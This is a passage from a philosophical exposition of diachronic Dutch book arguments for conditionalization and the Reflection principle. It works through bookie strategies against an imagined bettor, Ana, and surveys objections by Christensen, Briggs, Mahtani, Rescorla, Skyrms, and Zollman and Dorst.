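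Conditionalization follows from this, as Ana's under-reaction to barometers illustrates. Her credence that the barometer is falling is 0.5 now and will be 1 or 0 tonight, so each outcome must get a weight of 0.5. Her credence in "falling, and rain tomorrow" is 0.4 this morning, but tonight it will be 0.6 or 0, which averages to 0.3. The average would be 0.4 if her credence in rain rose to 0.8 on seeing a falling barometer, as conditionalization requires.

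The bookie can use these figures in a different strategy from Lewis's. In the morning he sells Ana a $1 bet on "falling, and rain tomorrow" for $0.40, and buys from her, for $0.30, a bet that pays $0.60 if the barometer is falling. She has spent a net $0.10. In the evening he reverses both trades at her new prices. Each bet is worth $0.60 to her if she has seen a falling barometer, and nothing if she has seen a steady one. Either way, the evening's trades cancel out and she has lost the $0.10.

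The bookie doesn't have to look at the barometer and, unlike in Lewis's strategy, it doesn't matter whether Ana read it correctly. Suppose that under Lewis's strategy she mistakes a steady barometer for a falling one, and her credence in rain goes to 0.6. The bookie buys her evening bet on rain for $0.60, but the conditional bet that was supposed to offset it has lapsed, so he loses his $0.60 if tomorrow is dry. Lewis assumed an idealized subject who can't mistake her evidence. Rescorla's theorem extends the argument to people who may become certain of something false, and Pettigrew explains that this works because the later bets are the same whatever the person comes to believe.

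Pettigrew is not fully certain that his principle is right. He imagines someone whose evidence permits two different sets of credences. In the evening, after a stressful day, she leans toward the more extreme set, and she knows that after a night's sleep she will hold the milder one, with no new evidence. She violates the principle, and a bookie who knows no more than she does can profit from her each night. Because the example assumes that both sets are permissible, any fault must lie in the move from one to the other, and Pettigrew has no strong conviction either way about whether that move is a fault.

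The bookies differ mainly in what they must know at the start:

| Principle enforced | Knowledge needed at the start | Knowledge needed later |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of probability | Her prices | None |
| Conditionalization, by Lewis's strategy | Her prices, what she might learn, and how she would respond | What she learned, and her new price |
| Conditionalization, when she may mistake her evidence | Her prices, what she might become certain of, and how she would respond | Her new prices |
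| Reflection | Her prices, including those for claims about her own later credence | Her new price |
| Present credence within the range of possible later ones | Her price, and a limit that all her possible later credences lie beyond | Her new price |
| Calcification | Her price, and the credence she will actually have later | Her new price, which he knew already |

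## Deciding whether the guaranteed loss shows a defect

The bookie takes a sure $2 from Ana because she distrusts the beliefs she has on gloomy evenings, even though he knows nothing that she doesn't. Rescorla denies that people like her face a sure loss, because he thinks the argument considers too narrow a range of gambling situations. If the loss is guaranteed, there is still the question of whether it shows something wrong with her attitude to her future beliefs. Van Fraassen thought in 1984 that it did. David Christensen's *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* argues that it doesn't, using imagined cases about a drug and a marriage.

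### A drug that makes people think they can fly

Christensen's example is a drug he called LSQ, which gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. If Ana learns this morning that she will have taken some by tonight, Reflection requires her to have that credence already, which is plainly bad advice.

A defender of Reflection could accept the result anyway, but Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, points out that they would also have to endorse taking a drug to become certain how a coin will land. Suppose a bookie will pay Ana $1 if she calls a coin toss correctly and charge her $2 if she gets it wrong. Her credence in heads is ½, so betting would lose her 50 cents on average, and she declines. Someone then offers her a free and harmless drug that will make her certain of heads or certain of tails, and she thinks the two equally likely. If she satisfies Reflection,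 she must believe that whichever side she becomes certain of will be the right one. She therefore expects to win $1 if she takes the drug and nothing if she doesn't, so she ought to take it.

Christensen also had a case in which Reflection conflicts with the laws of probability, which Miller (2022) recounts in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*. A friend who is usually reliable tells Ana that someone has spiked her drink. The drug would give her a credence of 0.95 in the claim that none of her credences is above 0.9. That credence would itself be above 0.9, so the claim would be false. The laws of probability therefore require her present credence in the claim, conditional on her later having credence 0.95 in it, to be 0, while Reflection requires it to be 0.95.

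If Ana says 0, the bookie from the last two sections can exploit her for violating Reflection. If she says 0.95, he can exploit her for violating the laws of probability. She is safe only if she gives no credence to what her friend told her, which would be unreasonable. (The friend may be mistaken, and Ana may stay sober all evening.) A sure loss that she can avoid only by ignoring good testimony is poor evidence that her credences are defective.

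### Two people with one bank account

Ana's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.5, and her husband Ben's is 0.75. The bookie buys a $1 bet on rain from Ana for $0.50 and sells the same bet to Ben for $0.75, so their joint account is $0.25 poorer whether or not it rains. This is a double-agent Dutch book, and Christensen used a couple like this one to argue that a sure loss need not be anyone's fault. Two reasonable people can disagree about the weather, even if they share a bank account.

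A defender of Reflection can reply that this bookie, like the prescient one, has to know both credences, whereas the bookie who exploits Ana's distrust of her evening judgment wins whatever her evening credence turns out to be. The fault therefore seems to lie in her morning opinions.

But the same is true of a bookie who exploits a wife's distrust of her husband. Christensen imagined a principle called Solidarity, which is Reflection with a spouse in place of a later self. It requires Ana's credence in any claim to be r, supposing that Ben's credence in it is r. Suppose Ana doesn't know Ben's credence in rain tomorrow. Her credence that it is 0.5 is 0.2. Supposing that it is 0.5, her own credence in rain is only 0.25, because she knows he is gloomy. These are the figures she had for her own evenings, so the same three bets work. The bookie buys the $40 conditional bet from Ana for $10 and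 sells her the $10 side bet on Ben's credence for $2. He then goes to Ben and, if Ben's credence is 0.5, sells him a $40 bet on rain for $20.

| | Ben at 0.5, rain | Ben at 0.5, dry | Ben at any other credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's two bets | −$22 | +$18 | −$2 |
| Ben's bet | +$20 | −$20 | no bet |
| The couple | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

The bookie doesn't need to know beforehand what Ben thinks, because he wins regardless. So if these bets show that Ana should trust her later self, they equally show that she should trust her husband about everything, and nobody accepts that.

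Christensen concluded that credences held at different times, like credences held by different people, don't have to cohere. The morning Ana and the evening Ana are the same person, while Ana and Ben are not, but the bets don't show why this difference matters. The Dutch book was meant to show that one person's credences should agree over time, so anyone who objects to Christensen on this ground needs a separate argument that they should.

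Computer scientists use the term Byzantine failure for what happens when a faulty component passes arbitrary values to the rest of a system and nothing catches the error. Miller argues that only reasoners with failures of this kind are open to Dutch books, whether made at a single time or over time, or to disagreements they can't resolve. Miller therefore sees no principled reason to hold that only Dutch books made at a single time count against a reasoner. But Miller grants that reasoners without such failures are not a norm for human beings, so the argument is of limited help to Ana, who is asking how much to trust a mind that she knows has faults.

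### Policies and predictions

If beliefs at different times need not cohere, the betting arguments for conditionalization and Reflection both fail. This was awkward for Christensen, who accepted conditionalization. Briggs accepts the betting argument for conditionalization but rejects van Fraassen's argument for Reflection.

Briggs replies to Christensen that people can't draw inferences or make plans unless their earlier and later beliefs fit together better than those of two strangers. The fit must allow people to change their minds, but it should rule out policies for changing beliefs that already look senseless to the person who has them. Skyrms likewise says that the bets test a set of prices together with a rule for revising them, and that critics who look only at the credences on two different days are bound to be sceptical.

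When Ana under-reacts to barometers, her morning credence in rain given a falling barometer is 0.8, but she also has a rule of moving to 0.6 if the barometer falls. Having both at once is more like planning to do something she already thinks is a mistake than like disagreeing with Ben.

When she worries about her evenings, she also simultaneously thinks that she may reach 0.5 and that 0.5 would be too high. But here she is predicting her gloom, not adopting it as a policy. Briggs needs a way to tell whether a sure loss comes from a bad policy or from a pessimistic prediction.

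Both bookies keep within Lewis's limit, so the bookie's information doesn't distinguish the two cases. Briggs's argument relies instead on a test of how the bets would have paid if the person's beliefs had been different.

### The suppositional test

Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because at least one of her beliefs must be false. Someone who believes that *she believes* both is what Briggs calls self-doubting. She may be wrong about this, and her beliefs may be coherent. She must be wrong about something, since either she is mistaken about what she believes or she really does hold contradictory beliefs, one of which is false. But her suspicion isn't itself contradictory, because people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs.

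Briggs compares this to G. E. Moore's puzzle about someone who believes that it is raining and also believes that she doesn't believe it. One of her beliefs must be false, but it could easily be raining without her believing it. Following Moore, Briggs distinguishes the two kinds of trouble by asking what one can coherently suppose.

A person is incoherent if the bets she actually makes, at her actual prices, would lose money in every possible world, including worlds in which her credences are different and she would have made other bets. If those bets lose only in worlds where she has the credences that led her to make them, the bookie still has a Dutch book, but it shows at worst self-doubt, not incoherence.

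Ana's three bets on the horse race lose $0.20 whichever horse wins and whatever she believes, so she is incoherent.

Now suppose that her prices are coherent, with "Comet or Dancer" at 0.8, but she has credence 0.1 that her price for it is really 0.6. The bookie sells her a bet for $0.02 that pays $0.20 if her price is 0.6. He also makes the same three trades on the horses at her prices, on the condition that they lapse unless her price for "Comet or Dancer" is 0.6. Her price is 0.8, so the trades lapse and she loses $0.02. But in a world where her price was 0.6, the trades made at 0.40, 0.40 and 0.80 would cancel out and she would be $0.18 ahead. Although all of these bets take place at one time, her only fault is that she doubts what her own prices are.

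The barometer example uses Lewis's assumption that the person can't mistake her evidence. Briggs takes this to mean that whatever she has learned is true in every world the test considers. If Ana has seen a steady barometer, she has two morning bets, which together lose $0.10 in every world where the barometer is steady. If she has seen it falling, she has three bets, which together lose $0.10 in every world where it is falling. The bets are about the barometer and the weather, so her beliefs in those worlds don't affect the loss. Failing to conditionalize is therefore incoherent.

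The result is different when she distrusts her evening credences. Suppose her credence tonight is 0.3, so she has only the two morning bets and is down $2. If her evening credence were 0.5 instead, the conditional bet would be in force and the side bet would pay.

| Ana's actual bets | World considered | Her total |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer steady: two morning bets | Steady, rain or dry | −$0.10 |
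| Barometer falling: all three bets | Falling, rain or dry | −$0.10 |
| Evening credence 0.3: two morning bets | Evening credence 0.3, rain or dry | −$2 |
| Evening credence 0.3: two morning bets | Evening credence 0.5, rain | −$22 |
| Evening credence 0.3: two morning bets | Evening credence 0.5, dry | +$18 |

In the last of these worlds she makes $18. She would in fact have bought the evening bet there too, which would have wiped out her gain, but the test keeps her actual bets fixed. So the Dutch book shows only that she doubts her later self. On this view, to violate Reflection is to suspect that one will fail to conditionalize, and a person can suspect this and still always conditionalize.

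Briggs thinks self-doubt is not even mildly irrational in itself. If you are liable to forget things, or somebody may force-feed you the drug LSQ, you ought to doubt yourself. Green and Hitchcock's Rational Joe can safely obey Reflection because he expects to stay rational. The rest of us would be unwise to copy him, just as we would be unwise to never apologize because angels never need to.

### When Reflection does hold

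For people who have no such doubts, Briggs proposes a weaker principle, Qualified Reflection. It requires Reflection only of a reasoner who is certain that she will conditionalize and that her evidence will be true. More exactly, for every item of evidence B that she might receive, she must be certain:

- that her later credence in A, given B, will be the same as her present credence in A given B;
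- that B will be true if she becomes certain of it.

Briggs also assumes that the agent knows her own present credences, that exactly one of the possible items of evidence is true, and that the agent can reasonably be certain that conditionalizing is the right way to update.

The proof is short. Collect all the items of evidence that would lead her to credence r in A, and call them B₁ to Bₖ. Since she is sure that she will conditionalize, these are the items for which P(A | B) = r. Since she is sure that her evidence will be true, she will end up at r exactly when one of them is true. So supposing that she will end up at r amounts to supposing that B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₖ is true, and

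P(A | P′(A) = r) = [P(A | B₁)P(B₁) + … + P(A | Bₖ)P(Bₖ)] / [P(B₁) + … + P(Bₖ)].

Every P(A | B) in the numerator equals r, so r factors out. The remaining sum equals the denominator, so the ratio is r.

LSQ can undermine either certainty. If the drug makes people over-react to ordinary evidence, Ana can't be sure that she will conditionalize. It might instead make her hallucinate God telling her that she can fly, and then she may conditionalize correctly on something false.

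Qualified Reflection still constrains present credences. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has strong evidence for a ground-breaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that she should take this into account now rather than stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. If she expects to conditionalize on true evidence, her present credence in the hypothesis, conditional on her later credence being 0.01, should be 0.01. The more likely she thinks that outcome is, the lower her overall credence should be now.

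### Persi the magician

Hardly anyone is certain of conditionalizing on true evidence, so Briggs adds a formula for people who aren't. Let D be the amount by which the reasoner, supposing that she reaches r, expects r to exceed the credence that her evidence would support. To calculate it, take each item of evidence B that she might have when she is at r, subtract from r her present credence in A given that she has B and is at r, and average the differences by how likely each item is:

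D = Σ [r − P(A | B and P′(A) = r)] × P(B | P′(A) = r).

Distorted Reflection is the principle that

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r − D.

This follows from the laws of probability alone. The weights add up to 1, so the r terms average to r, and the rest average to the left-hand side of the principle. Ana therefore satisfies the principle as long as her credences obey those laws. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which is useful because it breaks a quantity that is hard to estimate into parts that are easier to estimate.

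Persi, a magician, has a fair coin, and Ana is 90 per cent sure that he knows how it landed. She also knows that he is so eloquent that she will become certain of whatever he tells her. If he says "heads", there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows, a 5 per cent chance that he is guessing and right, and a 5 per cent chance that he is guessing and wrong. So her credence in heads should then be 0.95, but it will be 1, which makes D 0.05. Her present credence in heads, supposing that she will become certain of it, should also be 0.95, not 1.

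The average excess is the same even if she could, in principle, tell when he is guessing. Suppose he talks faster when he guesses. She has credence 0.45 that he will say "heads" slowly, which would justify certainty, and 0.05 that he will say it quickly, which would justify a credence of only 0.5. The average excess is then (0 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.05.

The same formula covers LSQ. Suppose that only God's announcement could justify a credence of 0.99 in flying, that Ana gives the announcement a one in a thousand chance, and that her credence in flying is otherwise 0.001. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that she will take the drug, her credence in flying, given that she will become convinced of it, should be about 0.01. If she thinks the drug is as unlikely as the announcement, that credence should be about 0.5.

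A bookie can make a sure profit from anyone who is going to talk to Persi. Ana will end up certain of heads or certain of tails, each with credence 0.5, and both certainties will be 0.05 too extreme. By the general formula for Reflection, this costs her 2.5 cents per dollar on each, or 5 cents in all. But she has reasons to go. If someone offers her Maher's bet on the coin, $1 for a correct call against $2 for a wrong one, talking to Persi is worth 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $2 = $0.85 to her on average. (Maher, who invented Persi, puts the chance that he is right at 0.9 and gets $0.70.)

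Maher uses the case to argue that distrusting a future belief is rational, but bringing about a belief that you now distrust usually isn't. He proves that, other things being equal, you can't expect to do better by choosing an act that leads to such a belief over one that doesn't. Other things aren't equal in Ana's case, because she learns something from Persi that she can't find out any other way.

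### Mahtani's objection

The suppositional test is weak in what it counts as evidence. It holds the barometer reading fixed across the worlds it considers, because Ana has seen it, but lets her evening credence vary. Yet Ana posts her prices on a board, so in the evening she presumably knows her credence in rain. If this knowledge is part of her evidence, the test must hold that credence fixed too. Then she loses $2 in every world considered, on her two morning bets if her credence is 0.3 and on her three bets if it is 0.5, so her distrust is incoherent by Briggs's own test.

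Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, concludes that the test sets the bar for coherence too high. An earlier version of the paper, *Diachronic Dutch Books*, makes the point by adapting an example from William Talbott. Ana is eating spaghetti. She suspects that she will later forget this and rely on the fact that she eats spaghetti one night in ten, giving her a credence of 0.1. Her present credence that she is eating spaghetti, conditional on this happening, is still far above 0.1, since the plate is in front of her. Briggs counts her as merely self-doubting. Mahtani adds that someone will later offer her a bet on the dinner, and that her response will reveal her own credence to her. It is hard to see how this could make her incoherent when she wasn't before.

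Briggs was willing, in correspondence with Mahtani, to accept the result, on the ground that a person is coherent over time only if she is certain that she will conditionalize, and not if she merely does so by luck. Mahtani responds with the example of a spectator at a chess game. A very reliable master tells the spectator that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. She knows the rules and could work out which player it is. She works through the moves quickly and gets the right answer, but isn't quite certain of it. It would be harsh to call her incoherent because she might have made a mistake. Briggs's reply also defeats the purpose of the test, since it counts a person as incoherent for suspecting that she will fail to conditionalize.

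Briggs could drop the special treatment of evidence and consider all possible worlds, whatever Ana has learned. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, shows that this would make the test too lenient. Suppose Ana has seen a falling barometer and made all three bets in Lewis's strategy, the last by selling a bet on rain for $0.60. In a world where the barometer was steady and the next day dry, the conditional bet lapses, the side bet loses her $0.10, and she keeps the $0.60. She is $0.50 ahead, so failing to conditionalize does not count as incoherent on this test either.

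Mahtani concludes in the 2012 paper that we should reject every argument that relies on bets made at different times, including the one for conditionalization. That may go too far. Briggs's distinction between being incoherent and suspecting oneself of incoherence is sound, and the chess spectator illustrates it well. But the objection shows that we can't use the bets to tell the two apart until we decide what to hold fixed, and Briggs gives no reason for holding the barometer fixed that wouldn't also apply to a credence Ana knows she has.

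Mahtani later proposed holding the world fixed and varying the meanings of the words. On this proposal, a person is incoherent if some set of bets she thinks fair would lose her money however the claims in them were interpreted, as long as logical words such as "not" and "all" kept their meanings. The horse-race bets meet this condition. The Reflection bets don't, because the words "my evening credence in rain is 0.5" might have meant something else, and the conditional bet could then lapse when the bookie has sold the evening bet, or stay in force when he hasn't.

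Mahtani argues that Lewis's strategy survives this test, but her argument seems to require that whatever Ana learns is true under every interpretation. This looks like Briggs's treatment of evidence again. Mahtani leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds. That depends on whether the bookie should be allowed to know in advance how Ana would respond to evidence, including when Ana forgets something in the meantime.

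### Refusing the first bet

Isaac Levi raised a much simpler objection in 1987, which Maher developed. Ana knows the bookie's plan. If she can see that making the morning bets will leave her $2 poorer whatever happens, she can decline them.

Maher denies that this conflicts with treating credences as prices. Suppose your credence in rain is ½ and someone offers you a bet on it at even odds, but you must pay tax on any winnings and can't deduct losses. You would refuse the bet even though your credence is still ½. For Ana, the evening offer works like the tax. If she isn't sure that the bookie will make that offer, the morning bets may be worth the risk, but then she is gambling rather than accepting a sure loss.

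Skyrms replies that this assumes the bookie will go home if Ana refuses, when he may come back in the evening anyway. If her credence in rain is 0.5 by then, she will buy his $40 bet on rain for $20, because it will look fair to her. This morning she thinks that in that case the bet would be worth only $10. She has credence 0.2 that her evening credence will be 0.5, so by refusing the morning bets she expects to lose 0.2 × $10 = $2, the same amount she would lose by accepting them.

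If the bookie adds a cent to each bet as a sweetener, Ana prefers to accept, because she collects two extra cents in the morning and her evening will be the same either way. Skyrms worked this out for conditionalization, and Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) extends it to Reflection. The bookie isn't bluffing, because if he shares Ana's morning opinions, he will be glad to sell her for $20 a bet that he thinks is worth $10.

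So foresight doesn't save her, provided that the bookie is persistent and that she can't bind herself in the morning to refuse him in the evening. Rabinowicz thinks this proviso applies to Dutch books generally. Even the horse-race bets work only on someone who considers them one at a time, since anyone who looked at all three together would see the loss and refuse them. He concludes that such arguments prove only that people who want to make their decisions piecemeal had better satisfy these principles. He doesn't think that Reflection is a requirement of rationality in itself. Levi held nearly the opposite view, that only the arguments about bets made at one time are valid.

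Skyrms's reply also helps explain Ana's $2, which is what she expects her gloom to cost her if she meets a bookie on a bad evening. Trusting her evening self would protect her from the three-bet strategy, but if she is right about her gloom, it would not stop her from overpaying that night. By contrast, a person who under-reacts to barometers because she has adopted a bad rule can switch to conditionalization and expect to lose nothing.

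Skyrms agrees with Maher that rationality doesn't require coherence at all costs. Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to convince him that it is safe to sail towards them. He could make this change of mind agree with conditionalization by deciding now that the rocks will be safe if he hears the song. Skyrms says that nothing in the betting argument implies he should.

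## Checking the assumption that the agent knows their own credences

The outcomes of two of the three bets against gloomy Ana depend partly on whether her evening credence in rain is 0.5, so somebody has to establish whether it is. So far Ana has written her prices on a board that both parties can read, which hides this difficulty.

Philosophers call a person introspective if she is certain what her own credences are. If her credence in rain is 0.5, she has credence 1 that her credence in rain is 0.5. Settling the bets for Reflection requires knowing her credences, unlike settling the bets for the laws of probability and for conditionalization, which are about horses, barometers and weather.

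The bookie's strategy relies on what Rescorla calls the credal access assumption, but people can't generally read each other's credences so reliably. Van Fraassen could reply that the bookie should know whatever Ana knows, and that she surely knows her own credence. Rescorla calls this second claim the credal introspection assumption, and he rejects it as well. Nobody knows their credences to fourteen decimal places, and people can be badly wrong about them. A defence lawyer who privately thinks his client is guilty may convince himself that he doesn't think so.

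### Is it irrational not to know one's own credences?

One might answer that people make such mistakes but a rational person wouldn't. Soshichi Uchii defended this view in 1973 with bets like the following. Suppose Ana's credence in rain is 0.5, but she is only 80% sure that it is. A bookie offers her $0.80 for a bet that pays him $1 if her credence in rain is 0.5, and she accepts. Since her credence is 0.5, she pays him $1 and loses $0.20 whether or not it rains.

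Sherrilyn Roush objected, and Rescorla agrees, that this loss isn't guaranteed in the relevant sense. If Ana bets on heads when the coin has landed tails, she will lose, but the coin could have landed heads. Similarly, her credence in rain could have been something other than 0.5. Briggs's suppositional test gives the same result. The bookie also breaks Lewis's limit, because he can be sure of a profit only if he knows that her credence is 0.5, which she doesn't know.

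A person can even have good reason to distrust her current credences. In Roush's example, you have seen a crime and suspect John, but you know that very confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Your credence that he did it, conditional on that credence being 0.95, may then reasonably be lower than 0.95. Jordan Howard Sobel had argued that this is incoherent, using van Fraassen's three bets, all placed at once. His version has the same weakness, since the bookie must know your credence to decide whether to offer the third bet.

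### A conditionalizer who is wrong about herself

Unlike Lewis, Rescorla allows Ana to become certain of something false. He requires only that the bookie become certain of the same thing. A sure loss is then a loss whatever is true and whatever they become certain of. He shows that, on this definition, someone who obeys the laws of probability and conditionalizes is never open to a sure loss, even if she violates Reflection.

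Gloomy Ana has credence 0.25 in rain, given that her evening credence in rain is 0.5. Suppose that in the evening she becomes certain that her credence in rain is 0.5. If she conditionalizes on this, her credence moves to 0.25, so she is now certain of something false about her own credence. The bookie is certain of it too, and offers her the $40 bet on rain for $20. She turns it down, because at 0.25 it is worth only $10 to her. If her evidence had to be true, she couldn't have conditionalized on it, since doing so would have made it false.

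Turning down the bet doesn't save her the $2, because her credence is really 0.25, so the conditional bet lapses and the side bet loses. To come out ahead, her actual credence must be 0.5 without either of them realizing it. Suppose her morning credence in rain, given an evening credence of 0.3, is 0.5. If she becomes certain that she is at 0.3, conditionalizing takes her to 0.5. The bookie thinks she is at 0.3 and offers her nothing. If the day is dry and the morning bets are settled by her actual credence, she makes $18.

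Rescorla illustrates the general result with two possible worlds, to which a person gives credences of ¼ and ¾. In each world she will become certain that she is in the other. For example, suppose Comet has run a race that Ana missed. Ana's credence that Comet won is ¼, and she is sure that by noon the prankster will have convinced her of the opposite of what happened. As with the coin under the cup, she violates Reflection, because her credence that Comet won, given that she will be certain it did, is 0.

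Ana still conditionalizes. When she becomes certain that Comet won, she adopts the credences she had that morning conditional on Comet winning.

The bookie tries the usual strategy. He can leave out the conditional bet, because its price is zero and it pays in neither world. In the morning he sells her, for $0.75, a side bet that pays $1 if she will be certain that Comet won. At noon, if they have both become certain that Comet won, he sells her a $1 bet on Comet for $1.

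| Ana's total | They become certain that Comet won | They become certain that Comet lost |
|---|---|---|
| World where Comet won | −$0.75 | −$0.75 |
| World where Comet lost | −$0.75 | +$0.25 |

She gains in the bottom right-hand corner, where the side bet pays and the bookie has not sold her the noon bet.

No other strategy loses her money in all four cases. She thinks her morning bets are fair, so they can't lose in both worlds. If she becomes certain of the truth about Comet in a world where they don't lose, her noon bets can't lose either, because she wouldn't accept a bet she was certain would lose.

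### Why the bets for conditionalization survive

Lewis's strategy fails when Ana misreads the barometer. Rescorla avoids this by having the bookie make the same evening offer whatever Ana and the bookie have become certain of, and by making the evening bet depend on the barometer.

Suppose again that Ana under-reacts to barometers, moving only to 0.6 if she becomes certain that the barometer is falling. The bookie makes the same two morning bets with her as in Lewis's strategy. In the evening he offers to buy back the $0.80 bet on rain for $0.60, and this deal too will lapse unless the barometer is falling. If she is certain that it is falling, the price is fair to her. If she is certain that it is steady, she expects the deal to lapse, so she has no objection to it. Whatever she believes about the barometer, she loses $0.10 if it is steady, and if it is falling she loses $0.20 on the two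 bets on rain and gains $0.10 on the side bet.

The bookie can try the same repair on gloomy Ana. Every evening, whatever they have become certain of, he offers her the $40 bet on rain for $20, to lapse unless her credence in rain really is 0.5. In the case where she made $18, she was certain that her credence was 0.3, so she now accepts a bet that she expects to lapse. Her credence is really 0.5, so the bet doesn't lapse and she ends the day down $2. If she is certain that her credence is 0.5, it has moved to 0.25 and she refuses the offer, but the conditional bet from the morning lapses and she is still down $2. She can gain only if she is certain that her credence is 0.5 and it really is. This can't happen if she conditionalizes, since her conditional credence was 0.25.

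So her immunity depends on counting a case that her own way of updating rules out. The same is true in the table for the horse race, where Ana avoids a loss only if she is right about Comet, and in the morning she gives that case no credence.

Rescorla grants that such cases are impossible given what the person has become certain of, but he counts them because they are possible from her point of view. She may not know how she will react to evidence, or what her credences are once she has reacted. This describes most people well, but not the prankster's victim, who has no doubt about how she will react. The definition he uses is therefore more demanding than "a loss in every case she takes seriously", and he leaves open what exactly makes a case possible from someone's point of view.

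Rescorla relies on the same notion when he considers a person who will in fact know her evening credence. Van Fraassen's original bets lose her money however the day turns out, but Rescorla denies that the loss is sure, because she can't rule out a failure of introspection. He compares her to someone who doubts that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Both names refer to Venus, so a bet that they are different things loses in every possible world, but the person who makes it can't tell that from what she knows.

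He concedes that there is a strong case for Reflection if a person cannot be wrong about her own credences and is certain of this. This doesn't trouble him, because nobody is like that. But it is hard to see why such a person should have to trust herself. Even if Ana were bound to know tonight that she had credence 0.99 that she could fly, she would have no better reason to think that she could.

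### A bookie who doesn't know what the words mean

Mahtani agrees that a coherent person can be unsure of her own credences. Her test of coherence varies the meanings of all but the logical words. In effect, the bookie can look up Ana's current credence in any sentence, but he doesn't know what the nonlogical words mean, so for all he knows "all whales are mammals" means that all fish are pencils.

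The idea comes from logic, where a set of claims is commonly called consistent if some interpretation of the non-logical words makes them all true. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation fails this test. The bookie charges her $1.10 in total for two bets, one on the claim and one on its negation, each paying $1 if it wins. He knows that exactly one will pay, whatever the claim means.

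He can't do this to gloomy Ana, because he can't tell that the claim "my evening credence in rain is 0.5" is about the number he sees next to "it will rain tomorrow". If "credence" meant half of one's credence, that claim would be false on an evening when the number was 0.5. The conditional bet would lapse, she would lose $2 on the side bet, and if it rained she would make $20 on the evening bet, leaving her $18 ahead.

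The same reinterpretation protects Ana if she is only 0.8 sure that her credence in rain is 0.5. The bookie has paid her $0.80 for a bet that her credence is 0.5, and if "credence" meant half-credence, she would owe nothing on it.

Rescorla accepts the conclusion about Reflection but not this argument for it. When two people bet on rain, they are betting on the weather. Whether the bet was good doesn't depend on what would have happened if the word "rain" had meant something else.

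In *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, Pust (2021) argues that Mahtani's test counts too many agents as coherent. Suppose Ana's credence is 0.4 that Ben is taller than Carla and Carla is taller than Dan, but only 0.2 that Ben is taller than Dan. An ordinary bookie sells her a $1 bet on the first claim for $0.40 and buys from her a $1 bet on the second for $0.20. She loses at least $0.20, because the first claim can't be true unless the second is. But if "is taller than" meant "is a parent of", the first could be true and the second false, and she would gain $0.80. So she is coherent on Mahtani's test, which seems wrong. The bets on Comet and Dancer show incoherence on this test only if the rule that two horses can't both win counts as part of the logic. If "win" meant "finish", both of her bets could pay, and she would make $0.80.

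One could enlarge the logic so that the bookie understands more words. There are logics of time, of obligation, of belief, and of words like "I" and "now", and Pust sees no principled reason to leave them out. But then "my", "now" and "credence" become logical words. The bookie will see a number next to some claim L and, further down, a claim that means "my credence in L is now 0.75". He won't know what L says, but he can tell which number the second claim is about, which is enough to exploit someone who is unsure of her own credences. Pust holds that this also restores the argument for Reflection, since Mahtani rejected both arguments for the same reason.

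Unlike the first objection, this second one depends on where one draws the boundary of logic, which has long been disputed. The first seems decisive against the test as a general account of incoherence. *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* (Mahtani 2020) goes much further, concluding that such theorems can't justify any principle of rationality.

### Learning one's credences by acting on them

Someone who can't look up her own credences may still learn them by watching what she does. Zollman and Dorst argue that the dispute about Reflection, in its expectation form, depends on whether she can learn them this way.

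In their example, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and Ana's credence in heads is 0.5. She knows that if it lands heads, she will become certain of heads, and that if it lands tails, her credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Her expected later credence is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

which is higher than her present credence.

If she finds herself still at 0.5, she ought to conclude that the coin landed tails. Zollman and Dorst describe two sorts of people who don't. A non-introspective person doesn't know that she is at 0.5. If the coin landed tails, she gives probability 0.5 to its having landed heads and the same probability to her being certain of heads. An unstable person knows that she is at 0.5, but she now takes seriously a possibility she had earlier ruled out, that the coin landed heads and she failed to become certain of it.

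If Ana posts prices, the bookie buys a $1 bet on heads from her today for $0.50. If her price tomorrow is $1, he does nothing, and she pays him $1 on the bet. If it is still $0.50, he sells her two $1 bets on heads for a total of $1, and both are worthless. She loses $0.50 either way.

The result is much the same if the bookie names the prices and Ana accepts any offer that looks fair or better. Today he buys ten $1 bets on heads from her for $5. Tomorrow he tests her by offering to sell one of them back for $0.99. If she accepts, he can tell that the coin landed heads, and she loses $4.99 overall. If she refuses, he can tell that it landed tails, so he sells her twenty $1 bets on heads for $10, and she loses $5 overall.

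Both strategies work on an unstable person, but a non-introspective person has a defence. When she is about to post a price of $0.50 for the second day running, or has just refused the $0.99 offer, she can infer that she would do this only if the coin had landed tails. The bookie relies on the same inference, so it would be unfair to deny it to her. Once she makes it, her credence in heads is 0. Her credence after acting will therefore be 1 or 0, which averages to 0.5, so she no longer violates Reflection. The bookie can still take her money if she doesn't make the inference.

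She does better if the bookie must decide today what he will offer on each day and can't react to anything she does. Zollman and Dorst call this a fixed-option book. It is still enough to beat an unstable person:

| Ana's gains and losses | Heads, and she is certain of it | Heads, but she is still at 0.5 | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's bet | −$1 | −$100 | +$2 |
| Tomorrow's bet | $0 | +$7 | −$3 |
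| Total | −$1 | −$93 | −$1 |

Today she is certain that the middle case won't happen, so the first bet is worth 50 cents to her. Tomorrow, if her credence is 0.5, she will think the middle case and tails are equally likely, so the second bet will be worth $2 to her.

No fixed-option book works against the non-introspective person. She might accept tomorrow's bet whether the coin lands heads or tails, only if it lands heads, or only if it lands tails, but in each case today's Ana expects the bet at least to break even. She expects the same of today's bet, so the two together can't lose on both heads and tails. More generally, she would be happy to leave any decision to her later self, whose credence will be either the same as hers or certain and correct. The gloomy Ana would not be happy to leave every decision to her evening self. If she is sure to know her evening credence, then every evening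 the bookie can offer her a $40 bet on rain for $20 that lapses unless her credence is 0.5. She will accept it every time, and these fixed offers cost her the usual $2.

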